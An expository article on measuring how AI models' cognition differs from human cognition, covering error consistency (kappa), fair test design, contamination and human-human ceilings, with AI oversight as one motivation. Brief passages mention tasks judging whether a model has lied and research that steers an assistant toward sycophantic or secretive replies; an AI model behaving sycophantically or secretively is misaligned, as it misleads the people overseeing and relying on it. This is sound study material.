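# Measuring how far the cognition of AI models differs from human cognition

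## What it means for a model to think unlike a person

People and AI models now do many of the same tasks, such as labelling photographs, answering exam questions and judging whether a plan is safe. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and computer science compare how they do them. A *divergence* is a measured difference between people and a model in responses, errors, features used, representations or computations. Most divergences do not show up in test scores, because a person and a model can get the same score while failing different questions.

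Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave 3,957 questions to paid human raters and to Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. The questions imitate the work of supervising an AI system, such as deciding whether a model has lied or whether an agent's plan is dangerous. Three raters answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human one. These small committees got 62.5% right and Sonnet got 65.3%. The right and wrong answers fell as follows:

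| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or the model would score 78.0%. The table shows that both fail on 22% of the questions, well above the roughly 13% (0.375 × 0.347) expected if their errors were independent. Their accuracies are close partly because Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%.

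On other material, models and people fail on more similar problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems that require finding the most likely explanation for some facts. Human accuracy was 48.7% on problems that at least three quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% on problems that at least three quarters of them answered correctly. So how alien a model looks depends on the task and on what "alien" means.

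### Four senses of "alien"

In the simplest sense, a model thinks unlike a person when its *responses* differ, either because it gives different answers or because it makes mistakes on different items. The table above measures only this kind of difference. Even here, accuracy can differ from agreement with people, because a model that correctly names an object most people misname gains accuracy but loses agreement. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) scored vision models' names for silhouettes against both the true object and the most common answer from ten human observers, and found that the two scores diverged.

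A model can also give the human answer while relying on different *features* of the input. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) measured how the accuracy of people and vision models changed as images became more distorted. If a distortion reduces a model's accuracy more than people's, the model probably relies on features that the distortion destroys. If the model's accuracy falls less, it is using something that people ignore or give little weight.

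The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes an experiment in which people and models saw a few coloured grids change according to a hidden rule, then had to produce a new grid and state the rule. When they produced the right grid, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, and the models, which included OpenAI's o3, did so about 70% of the time. The models received the colours as digits, and one stated a rule about numerical properties of those digits, which a person looking at colours could not have used.

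A model can also differ from a person in its *representations*, the patterns of internal activity that stand for its inputs. Two systems might both call a dolphin a dolphin while one represents it as close to sharks and the other as close to cows. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) points out that two systems that behave alike must both represent some of the same features, so some match is unavoidable. Human brains match one another only imperfectly, so it is hard to say how closely a network's representations must match a brain's to count as the same.

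The remaining sense concerns *computation*, the steps that lead from input to answer. It is the hardest to measure, and people often mean it when they ask whether a model "really" thinks as they do.

### Equal output, different process

Matching answers cannot settle whether a model thinks like a person, because different procedures can produce the same answers. For example, quicksort and mergesort are two methods of sorting numbers. Given the list 5, 2, 8, 1, quicksort picks one number, say the 5, moves everything smaller to its left and everything larger to its right, and repeats this on each side. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half, then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Both return 1, 2, 5, 8, and they agree on every other list of numbers too, so no test of final answers can tell them apart.

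Intermediate steps and effort can distinguish two sorting methods that produce the same output. Partway through sorting the same four numbers, quicksort has 2, 1, 5, 8 after its first division, while mergesort has 2, 5, 1, 8 after sorting the two halves. On eight numbers already in order, a quicksort that always picks the first number makes 28 comparisons, and a standard mergesort makes 12. Psychologists similarly use errors and response times to infer hidden steps in people. A match in effort suggests, but does not establish, that two systems work the same way. MIT News reported that the researchers de Varda and Fedorenko had found a striking match between people and reasoning models, in that problems which take people longer also draw longer written reasoning from the models. The researchers added that they did not yet know whether the models use representations similar to the brain's.

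The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels of analysis that are now standard in cognitive science, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, solve the same computational problem but differ at the algorithmic level because they use different procedures to sort a list. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that engineers know the hardware, code and training objective of language models but fail to predict many of the models' abilities from them. Nobody designed the procedures that matter, which training encoded in billions of parameters.

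The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), Richardson, Varlet and colleagues consider strong equivalence too demanding a standard for comparing a brain with a computer. They propose a coarser one, based on whether both systems show certain features of process, such as repeated trial and revision or holding back an answer under uncertainty. Their list of seven features is open to doubt, but any such comparison seems to require choosing how finely to distinguish processes. Even sorting programs can be hard to divide into distinct algorithms. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) describes a chain of programs, for lists of a fixed length, that leads from mergesort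 to insertion sort, which puts one number at a time into its place. Each program closely resembles the next, though mergesort and insertion sort are plainly different methods.

Different behaviour is no easier to interpret than equal behaviour, because it can have several causes. The model may lack an ability, and one then has to find out which. Mitchell found that models which saw the puzzle grids as images sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it because they had misjudged the size of the grid. The model may also be more able than people. Ku and colleagues cite experiments in which models that reasoned in writing before choosing between gambles almost always took the one with the highest expected value, which people do much less reliably. Or the model may use a different strategy that works about as well, as with the rules about digits. Counting disagreements does not distinguish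 these cases, which call for quite different responses from anyone relying on the model.

### How the models are made

What one should expect of a model depends partly on its training, and three types of model matter here.

A *language model* takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a neural network design in which each position in the text draws information from other positions. In *pre-training*, the model processes a huge amount of mostly human writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. *Post-training* turns the result into an assistant. Developers reinforce answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as matching the known solution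 to a mathematics problem. Reasoning models are language models that have also learned to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

A *vision model* takes in the colour values of an image's pixels. The classic kind returns one label from a fixed list and learns from photographs that people have labelled, often more than a million of them. Other vision models learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches of a picture.

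A *vision-language model* handles both images and text. Some learn to match images with their captions. Those used in chat assistants convert an image into a series of vectors, which a language model processes alongside the text tokens. They learn to write descriptions and answer questions by training on pairs of images and text.

### Should a model come to resemble people?

On the Preposterous Universe podcast page *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), the physicist Sean Carroll says that training has either given models the same mechanisms people use to think or given them a different way to produce the same outputs.

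Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that training a model to predict human text rewards human-like structure, because people write with aims in mind and a model that captures those aims will predict their writing better. They also argue that a simple objective need not yield a simple system, since evolution produced human minds by selecting for little more than leaving descendants.

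In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the argument to the finished assistant. To continue a story well, a model has to represent what its characters want and believe. They argue that post-training then selects and refines one such character, the Assistant. Their best evidence is that patterns of activity inside the model that appear when it processes text about sycophantic or secretive people also shape the Assistant. When researchers inject those patterns, the Assistant's replies become sycophantic or secretive. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, note a possible bias in this evidence. Patterns carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so current tools may find a disproportionate number of them.

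The 2023 forum post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* replies that predicting a thing does not require working like it. It gives the example of a programmer who works out in her head what a short Python program will print. She gets the right output without running machine code in her head. The post adds that when a model and an inattentive person make similar mistakes, the likely reason is that they have similar skill at an ill-defined task, since there are many ways to arrive at the same wrong answer.

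Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, discuss a version of this objection from the linguist Philip Resnik. If aliens learned to write by reading everything people have written, their brains need not work like ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks do it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation. Futrell and Mahowald put more trust in convergence, the idea that a hard enough task has few workable solutions, so systems that master it end up alike. Resnik doubts that this carries over from vision to language, because language splits into very distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald answer that human sentence processing looks much more unified than that, but they grant that systems expected to converge in theory may not do so in practice.

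In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) list seven ways in which human and machine judgement differ. Models lack, among other things, contact with the world, lived experience, motivation and awareness of their own errors. The researchers argue that a language model learns which words follow which, and that more data only refines this. Quattrociocchi describes an experiment in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources. When their ratings were similar, the people appealed to facts and past events, while the models appealed to patterns of wording.

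That experiment supports less than it seems to, because a model's stated justification is itself text, which Richardson and colleagues note is an unreliable record of the computation behind an answer. The wider argument also has a gap. Futrell and Mahowald observe that people learn language from sound but can represent more than sounds, and they cite experiments that find grammatical hierarchy inside language models.

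Better evidence that models think differently from people comes from predictions derived from the training objective. A model that learned by predicting text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency is irrelevant. Ku and colleagues describe such a test on GPT-4, a model from 2023. Asked to count the letters in a list, the model was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Few people would show that pattern, though newer models may well count correctly.

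Marks and colleagues explain oddities of this sort by comparing the model to a novelist who does not know at what temperature water boils and so gives a clever character a foolish line. The character is human-like, and the error comes from the novelist's limits. This may be right, but it makes their view hard to refute, since they can attribute any strange mistake to the novelist rather than the character. Whether or not they are right, the mistake still affects someone who has to act on the model's answer.

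Much of the dispute eases once people specify which sense of divergence they mean. Training on human text is a good reason to expect human-like responses, and perhaps human-like concepts, on the subjects that people write about. It is a weaker reason to expect the same computational steps, and it hardly applies to a vision model trained only on labelled photographs. The essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* makes a related complaint about how both sides argue. Critics say that models make errors and defenders say that people do too, but neither side looks at which errors occur and in what pattern.

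### Why overseers care

Oversight means checking a model's outputs or conduct to catch and correct mistakes and harmful behaviour. People learned to check work by checking one another. Schneier and Sanders (2025) note in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that casinos rotate their dealers because attention fades, and surgical teams count instruments because people leave them behind. Such routines depend on human mistakes following familiar patterns. People make more mistakes at the edge of their knowledge and when they are tired, and they will often admit when they are out of their depth. An experienced checker can therefore sample the hard parts of a job and trust the rest.

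Schneier and Sanders argue that this shortcut fails with language models, because the models make errors on easy and hard questions alike, and with the same confidence as when they are correct. They offer examples rather than counts, and later data weaken their claim about confidence. Shi and colleagues asked models how sure they were of each answer. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet stated higher confidence in the correct one about 73% of the time, and Google's Gemini did so 68% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Stated confidence therefore helps identify errors, but an overseer who read only the answers that the model marked as doubtful would still miss many of them.

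Some behavior that seems odd in models also occurs in people. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, and Schneier and Sanders point out that opinion pollsters have long seen the same effect in people. One can check a model for this by asking it the same question many times in slightly different words and comparing the answers, which few human workers would tolerate.

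## Setting up a fair comparison between people and models

A measured difference between people and a model can come from the systems themselves or from the testing method. If people get practice and the model does not, or if the model has to answer in one word while people can take their time, the scores may differ for reasons that have little to do with how either works. A careless test can also make two different systems look alike.

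### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. A tired English speaker who says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines neglect this distinction, while psychologists who study infants and animals depend on it. For example, babies expect unsupported objects to fall, even though they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Researchers tested this with puppet shows, which babies can watch without having to control their hands, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support.

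Fairer tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised near people never learn to speak, but that might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which was stronger evidence of a real difference in capacity.

Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fair: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. A difference that remains after these adjustments is more likely to be deep, though it may still be narrower than it looks. Firestone gives the example of nine image-recognition networks that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke,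 Borowski and colleagues (2020) got high accuracy on problems of this kind from a larger network that had first been trained on photographs. The failure was therefore specific to the nine networks and their training.

### Which people, and which items

Results depend on which people the models are compared with. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) asked 120 ordinary speakers to rate seven sentences that other researchers had used to show that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 misjudge grammar. The average ratings contradicted the supposedly correct verdict on six of the seven sentences and agreed with the models on five, so the models had failed to match an expert standard that most speakers do not meet either.

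The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this mistake "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he complains that critics examine machines' scores closely but pay very little attention to how researchers choose and score the human group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, calls for developers to report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's.

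The choice of items can also favour one side. In an experiment that Funke and colleagues re-examined, researchers cropped photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object, and recognition fell suddenly at the last step. The "recognition gap", the share of people who recognised the smallest usable crop minus the share who recognised the next one down, averaged 0.71. On the same crops, the gap for vision models was only 0.14, and the researchers concluded that human vision relies on critical features that models do not use. But they had used people to find the crops. When Funke and colleagues searched for the smallest crops that a model could recognise, the model's gap was 0.99. People and models both show the sudden drop, but they need different fragments of a picture.

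### Instructions, practice and time

One way to match instructions is to generate the human and model versions of a test from the same source. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted 258 psychology experiments into a standard file format. Software turns each file into both a web page for people and a prompt for the model, with the same instructions, materials and answer options.

Giving a model the same instructions as people does not guarantee that it understands the task. In the n-back task, participants see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter *n* steps earlier. In an earlier study, researchers found that GPT-3.5 got much worse as *n* rose from 1 to 3, and interpreted this as a memory limit like the human one. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had models name the letter they were comparing with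 the current one. When asked to look two letters back, the weakest model almost always named the letter one back, so it was doing a different task. Middling models, including GPT-3.5, tended to start correctly and drift into the wrong task as their errors built up. The strongest model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time at two back and 93% at three. The weaker models had seemed to share a human memory limit because they understood the instructions poorly.

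Practice also affects performance. When Hu and Lewis showed Llama worked examples of all the easier versions beforehand, its accuracy on the 10-back task rose from 72% to 85%.

The best-known dispute about practice concerns nested grammar. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", one subject and verb (man, holds) sit inside another pair (keys, are). In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues gave such sentences to four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They stopped each sentence before a verb and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the correct form ("holds") or the wrong one ("hold"). The models made few errors on sentences without a phrase like "near the cabinets", but when one was added, they did worse than chance on the inner verb if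 the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side were plural.

The human results came from an earlier experiment in Italian, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Its 61 participants, all psychology students, looked for errors in 540 sentences over two sessions. Each session began with 40 training trials, and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas GPT-2 had received no instructions, examples or feedback. Even with this help, the students only narrowly beat chance on the hardest inner verbs (p = 0.028).

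Andrew Lampinen re-examined the comparison in 2024, and *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) summarises the results. Lampinen put either two or eight example sentences before each test sentence and used two sizes of Chinchilla, a model from DeepMind. With two examples, which is less guidance than the students had, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and the larger one beat them on almost every structure. Chinchilla is much bigger than GPT-2, so the examples were not the only difference from the original test. But both Chinchilla models also improved significantly when they were given eight examples instead of two, and in that comparison only the number of examples changed. The original finding still describes what GPT-2 does without guidance, but it is poor evidence that people have a grammatical capacity that language models lack.

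Time limits are harder to match, because a model does not read at a human pace. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) showed people each word for 400 milliseconds and counted any answer that took longer than five seconds as wrong. With these limits, a slow reader gets the same score as a confused one. Each person did two practice items and one real one, which kept fatigue and learning out of the results.

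Whether people can reread a text while answering questions about it can determine whether they score above or below a model. An earlier study had reported 90% human accuracy on short puzzles about who did what to whom, well above the models. Goldberg and colleagues gave the same puzzles to new participants and let half of them look back at the statement while answering. Those participants got 85.2% right, while the others got 73.0%, compared with 81% for GPT-4. Goldberg and colleagues consider the condition without rereading more natural, but it may not be fairer. A transformer can draw on the whole statement while it processes the question, so its situation is arguably closer to that of the people who could reread.

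The amount of text a model can write before answering is the closest equivalent to a person's thinking time. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 46 people each played 100 games under instructions that matched the models' prompts. Some models had to answer with a single token, some could write up to 500 tokens first, and reasoning models ran at low or high effort. Extended reasoning let models match or beat people at drawing inferences, though not at sampling information. A researcher who tested only one setting could have reported that people were better at inference or that they had no advantage, depending on the setting.

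### Reading out answers and repeating runs

A model may have the capacity a test is meant to measure but fail to show it in the required format. A false-belief test, for example, asks what a character with a mistaken belief will do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model without post-training may be unable to answer such a test in the required format, yet still assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the story. Similarly, when Goldberg and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama-2-70B assigned to right and wrong answers to the puzzles, the right answer had the higher probability on every item.

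When researchers read a model's probabilities, they supply the candidate answers and measure a preference that the model might never act on, whereas people have to commit to an answer. Reading probabilities is a good way to look for competence, but anyone who will rely on the model's written answers needs to test those answers.

Restricting a model's answers can also make it look strange. Some vision models confidently label patterned noise as "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list and cannot answer "grey stripes". In an experiment Firestone describes, people given the same restriction picked the model's label more often than chance would predict. Open-ended answers avoid this problem but can be scored badly. When Goldberg and colleagues rescored written answers from the earlier puzzle study, they judged that the original scorers had marked a quarter of them too harshly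 or incorrectly.

A single answer may also be unrepresentative, because language models usually pick each token partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. Wu and colleagues ran every trial ten times per model. They found that a model's repeated answers vary very little, so ten runs are not equivalent to testing ten people. More runs measure one model's behaviour more precisely but provide no information about other models. Comparing errors item by item also takes far more trials than comparing averages.

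People guess too, so *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 49 people a second try, later in the session, at every question they had got wrong. The questions had two options, so someone who was guessing should get about half of them right on the second attempt, while someone with a stable misconception should repeat the error. For the models, the study shuffled the order of the options, because a model that favours the first option would otherwise seem to know the answer or not depending on where it appeared. Goldberg and colleagues avoided repeating questions because people may take a repeat as a hint that they were wrong.

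### Bias in both directions

In a 2025 talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Melanie Mitchell urged AI researchers to borrow methods from the study of babies and animals. Her write-up, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, emphasises above all control experiments that could disprove the favoured explanation. In 1904 a German commission accepted that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, partly because he tapped out correct answers even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer, and with questioners whose faces he could not see. Hans failed both tests because he had been reading people's expressions to learn when to stop tapping.

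Mitchell's other main case is still unsettled. Researchers reported in 2007 that babies prefer a puppet that helps another climb a hill over one that pushes it down. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they changed which scenes had the bounce, the babies' preference changed too. The original lead author disputed those experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell thinks such exchanges are too rare in AI research. She also advises researchers to watch their tendency to see human traits in machines, vary test items, investigate how a system gets its answers, distinguish performance from competence, analyse errors, and publish negative results.

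Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that AI researchers use the distinction between performance and competence almost entirely to discount models' successes, and rarely to question their failures. They call this anthropocentric bias, which is roughly holding models to human standards without good reason. One form, *auxiliary oversight*, is treating every failure as proof of a missing capacity and ignoring other causes, such as unfamiliar instructions or too little room to reason. The other, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is dismissing a success because the model reached it in a way people don't. On their view, a model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person adds that way, but a model that looks up memorised sums cannot. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in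 which researchers excuse people's slips as performance errors but expect near-perfect accuracy from models.

Anyone can use this argument to excuse any failure by naming an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf limit it to obstacles that actually lower performance and are unrelated to the capacity being tested. In practice, a researcher has to remove the obstacle and see whether performance recovers, as Lampinen did. Even when a model's unfamiliar method works, its difference from the human method is worth recording, because the two may fail on different inputs.

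### How well people agree with one another

Suppose a model's ratings of some stories correlate at 0.70 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. That number means little unless we know the *human–human ceiling*, which is how closely people agree with one another on the same measure.

Researchers often estimate it by *split-half reliability*. They divide the participants at random into two halves, average each half's answers to every item, and correlate the two lists of averages. Wu and colleagues repeat this over 100 random splits and take the mean. The result, *r*, is too low for the full data, because each half contains half as many people and so has noisier averages. The Spearman–Brown correction adjusts for this:

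corrected reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

The formula follows from treating each half's average as a true value plus independent noise. If the true values have variance *S* across items and the noise has variance *N*, the halves correlate at *r* = *S*/(*S* + *N*). Pooling the two halves cuts the noise variance to *N*/2, so the reliability becomes *S*/(*S* + *N*/2), which equals 2*r*/(1 + *r*). A half-sample correlation of 0.80 therefore gives a pooled reliability of 1.60/1.80, or 0.89.

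The ceiling is the correlation to expect between these participants' averages and those of a second group of the same size. The model's correlation of 0.70 is clearly below the ceiling of 0.89. If the two halves of the participant group had correlated at only 0.54, the ceiling would be 0.70, and the model would agree with people as well as another group of people does.

The ceiling also depends on whether the model is being compared with a group or an individual. The general formula for the correlation between the averages of two groups of *k* people is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is now the correlation between two individuals. If *r* is 0.20, the averages of two groups of 40 will correlate at 0.91, but one person will correlate with the average of 40 others at only about 0.43. A model that correlates with the group average at 0.60 would then match it less well than a second group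 would, but better than a typical individual would.

Wu and colleagues report squared correlations. Their human ceilings average 0.93 for text, 0.95 for images and 0.92 for video, and the best model reached 0.59 on text. Squaring the corrected value sets the ceiling lower than the best score a model could reach. In the worked example it gives 0.79, while a model that knew every item's true value would have a squared correlation of 0.89 with the noisy averages. But split halves can overstate how consistent people's answers are, because both halves come from the same study. When Wu and colleagues reran 15 of the experiments with 521 new people, the squared correlation with the original averages was 0.84.

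### Testing for contamination

*Contamination* is the presence of a test, or its published results, in a model's training data. It can distort a comparison in either direction. A model that has memorised the correct answers will look better than people, and one that has learned published human responses may look more human than it is.

One check is to alter the items. Mitchell and Martha Lewis took puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and set them in an alphabet with some letters out of order. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models they tested did substantially worse. That could mean that the models had relied on familiar material. Millière and Rathkopf describe a reply from other researchers, who argued that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which those models did badly without a tool for running code. Researchers should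 therefore give altered items to people as well, and separately test any skill that the change newly requires.

A second check uses items that nobody has published. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) paired published stories about possible rule-breaking, such as bringing a vehicle into a park, with newly written ones. Each person and each instance of a model saw only one set. Comparing people's scores on the two sets shows whether the new items are harder. If people scored 80% on the old items and 78% on the new ones, while a model scored 95% and 80%, 13 points of the model's 15-point drop would need another explanation, such as contamination.

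Researchers can also ask the model where the material comes from. Wu and colleagues gave models without internet access the materials of published experiments and asked for each paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 29 exact titles out of 175. Its answers were not significantly closer to human ones on the studies whose titles it recalled better (r = 0.11, p = 0.18). This is the weakest of the three checks, because a model may have learned from a paper without being able to name it.

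### A short checklist

- Say who the human participants are, and why they are the right comparison.
- Check that neither side's successes or failures determined the choice of items.
- Give both sides the same instructions, examples and feedback, and confirm that both are doing the intended task.
- Report time limits, rereading and the amount of reasoning allowed, and try more than one setting.
- Score people's and models' answers by the same rules, and shuffle the options.
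- Repeat the model's runs, and do not count them as separate participants.
- Report the human–human ceiling next to every model score.
- Include new or altered items, and give them to people too.
- Before calling a failure a missing capacity, remove the likeliest obstacle and test again.

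## Measuring whether people and models fail on the same items

Researchers check whether a person and a model fail on the same items by giving both the same test, marking each answer right or wrong, and comparing the marks. *Error consistency*, written κ (kappa), measures how far the marks agree beyond the level expected by chance given the two accuracies. Jacob Cohen published the formula in 1960 as a measure of agreement between human raters, and Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it to compare people with neural networks.

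### Calculating κ

Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two decision makers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of the items even if they never make the same mistake. The calculation therefore subtracts the agreement that chance would give:

- *Observed agreement* is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong.
- *Expected agreement* is the share on which they would agree if their errors were independent. With accuracies p1 and p2, it is p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).
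- κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A κ of 1 means the two fail on exactly the same items, and a κ of 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance would predict. A negative κ means they tend to fail on different items.

Suppose a person is right on 75% of items and a model on 90%, as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70% | 5% | 75% |
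| Person wrong | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Total | 90% | 10% | 100% |

Observed agreement is 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75. Expected agreement is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70. So κ is 0.05/0.30, or 0.17. Both are wrong on 5% of items, twice the 2.5% expected if their errors were independent, but κ is still low.

One reason is that unequal accuracy limits the score. The person misses 25% of the items and the model 10%, so even if the person missed every item the model missed, they would still differ on 15%. The highest possible observed agreement is 1 − |p1 − p2|, which here is 0.85, so the highest possible κ is 0.15/0.30, or 0.50.

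Shi and colleagues compared human raters with Sonnet on the oversight questions. Observed agreement was 0.718 and expected agreement was 0.538, so the same formula gives a κ of about 0.39. The raters and Sonnet were nearly equally accurate, so κ could have been as high as 0.94.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains κ more intuitively by supposing that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and answers the rest independently. If the two have the same accuracy, κ equals the share copied. If their accuracies differ, the share needed to produce a given κ depends on who copies whom. In the worked example, the model would have to copy 13% of the person's results, or the person 28% of the model's, to produce the same κ of 0.17.

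κ can't show whether a person and a model fail on the same items if either makes no mistakes. If only one of them makes mistakes, κ is 0 no matter how many, and if neither does, the formula divides by zero.

Mixing easy and hard items causes the opposite problem. Suppose two systems are both 95% accurate on clear images and 50% accurate on blurred ones, with independent errors within each set. κ is 0 on each set, but 0.25 on an equal mix of the two, because both systems fail more often on the blurred images. To test whether the systems' errors overlap for any other reason, a researcher should calculate κ separately at each level of difficulty and then average the results. Shi and colleagues' questions came from several different tasks, so differences in difficulty may account for some of the 0.39.

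### The first comparisons with image networks

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) used pictures and human answers from an earlier experiment, in which ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The set included 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 images whose shape and texture suggested different categories. For those 1,280 images, the shape counted as the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues compared these people with sixteen convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image. All sixteen had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

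On all three sets, the networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. The highest κ, 0.79, was between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer network from different design families. The κ between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the shape–texture images, and somewhat higher on the silhouettes. AlexNet, a network from 2012, was as consistent with people as much newer networks were.

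The study also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its designers had modelled on the visual system. It had done very well on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain. On the shape–texture images, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.33. CORnet-S and ResNet-50, an ordinary network, each had a κ of 0.07 with people, while their κ with each other was 0.71.

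Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. But the accuracies they report leave κ little room on two of the three sets:

| Images | People's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line drawings | 87% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Shape–texture conflicts | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | 0.55 |

A κ near zero on the line drawings was therefore unavoidable, and 0.07 on the shape–texture images is more than half the maximum possible. ResNet-50 differs from people on these pictures, since it fails to recognise most of them. But the accuracies already show that, and κ adds little. The agreement among the networks is stronger evidence, because their accuracies were much closer to one another.

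### Models catch up in accuracy

The next study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), was much larger. It tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images and collected 85,120 human answers. Five sets changed the style or content of the pictures, for instance by turning them into sketches. The other twelve applied distortions such as blur, noise, low contrast and rotation. The researchers chose *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning kinds that were rare or absent in a model's training data, because people and models both make few errors on ordinary photographs, which leaves little to compare. Several people saw exactly the same images. In an earlier experiment with twelve of these distortions they had not, so its data could not support an item-by-item comparison.

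By 2021 the best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise that cut off further processing. Geirhos and colleagues limited viewing this way to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass, and they note that people might do better with more time.

Averaged over all 17 sets, however, models' κ with people stayed well below the κ between people. On twelve sets, more accurate models were no more consistent with people. Most of these sets were distortions on which models had become more accurate than people. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, shape–texture conflicts and blur), people were still more accurate, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly.

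Part of this split arises because the maximum possible κ depends on how accurate people and the model are. It rises as the model's accuracy approaches that of people, then falls as the model surpasses them. If people are 75% accurate, κ can reach at most 0.67 for a model at 60%, 1 at 75%, 0.50 at 90% and 0.27 at 95%. Klein and colleagues criticise the benchmark for this reason, noting that pairs of people had closer accuracies than pairs of a person and a model, so a higher κ between people would be expected from the start.

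Accuracy only partly explains how consistent a model's errors are with people's. On sketches, some models trained on very large collections were more consistent with people than with standard models. OpenAI's CLIP, trained to match 400 million images with text from the web, was the most human-like model overall. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was highly accurate but had a low κ with people, so a large training set was not enough to make a model's errors human-like.

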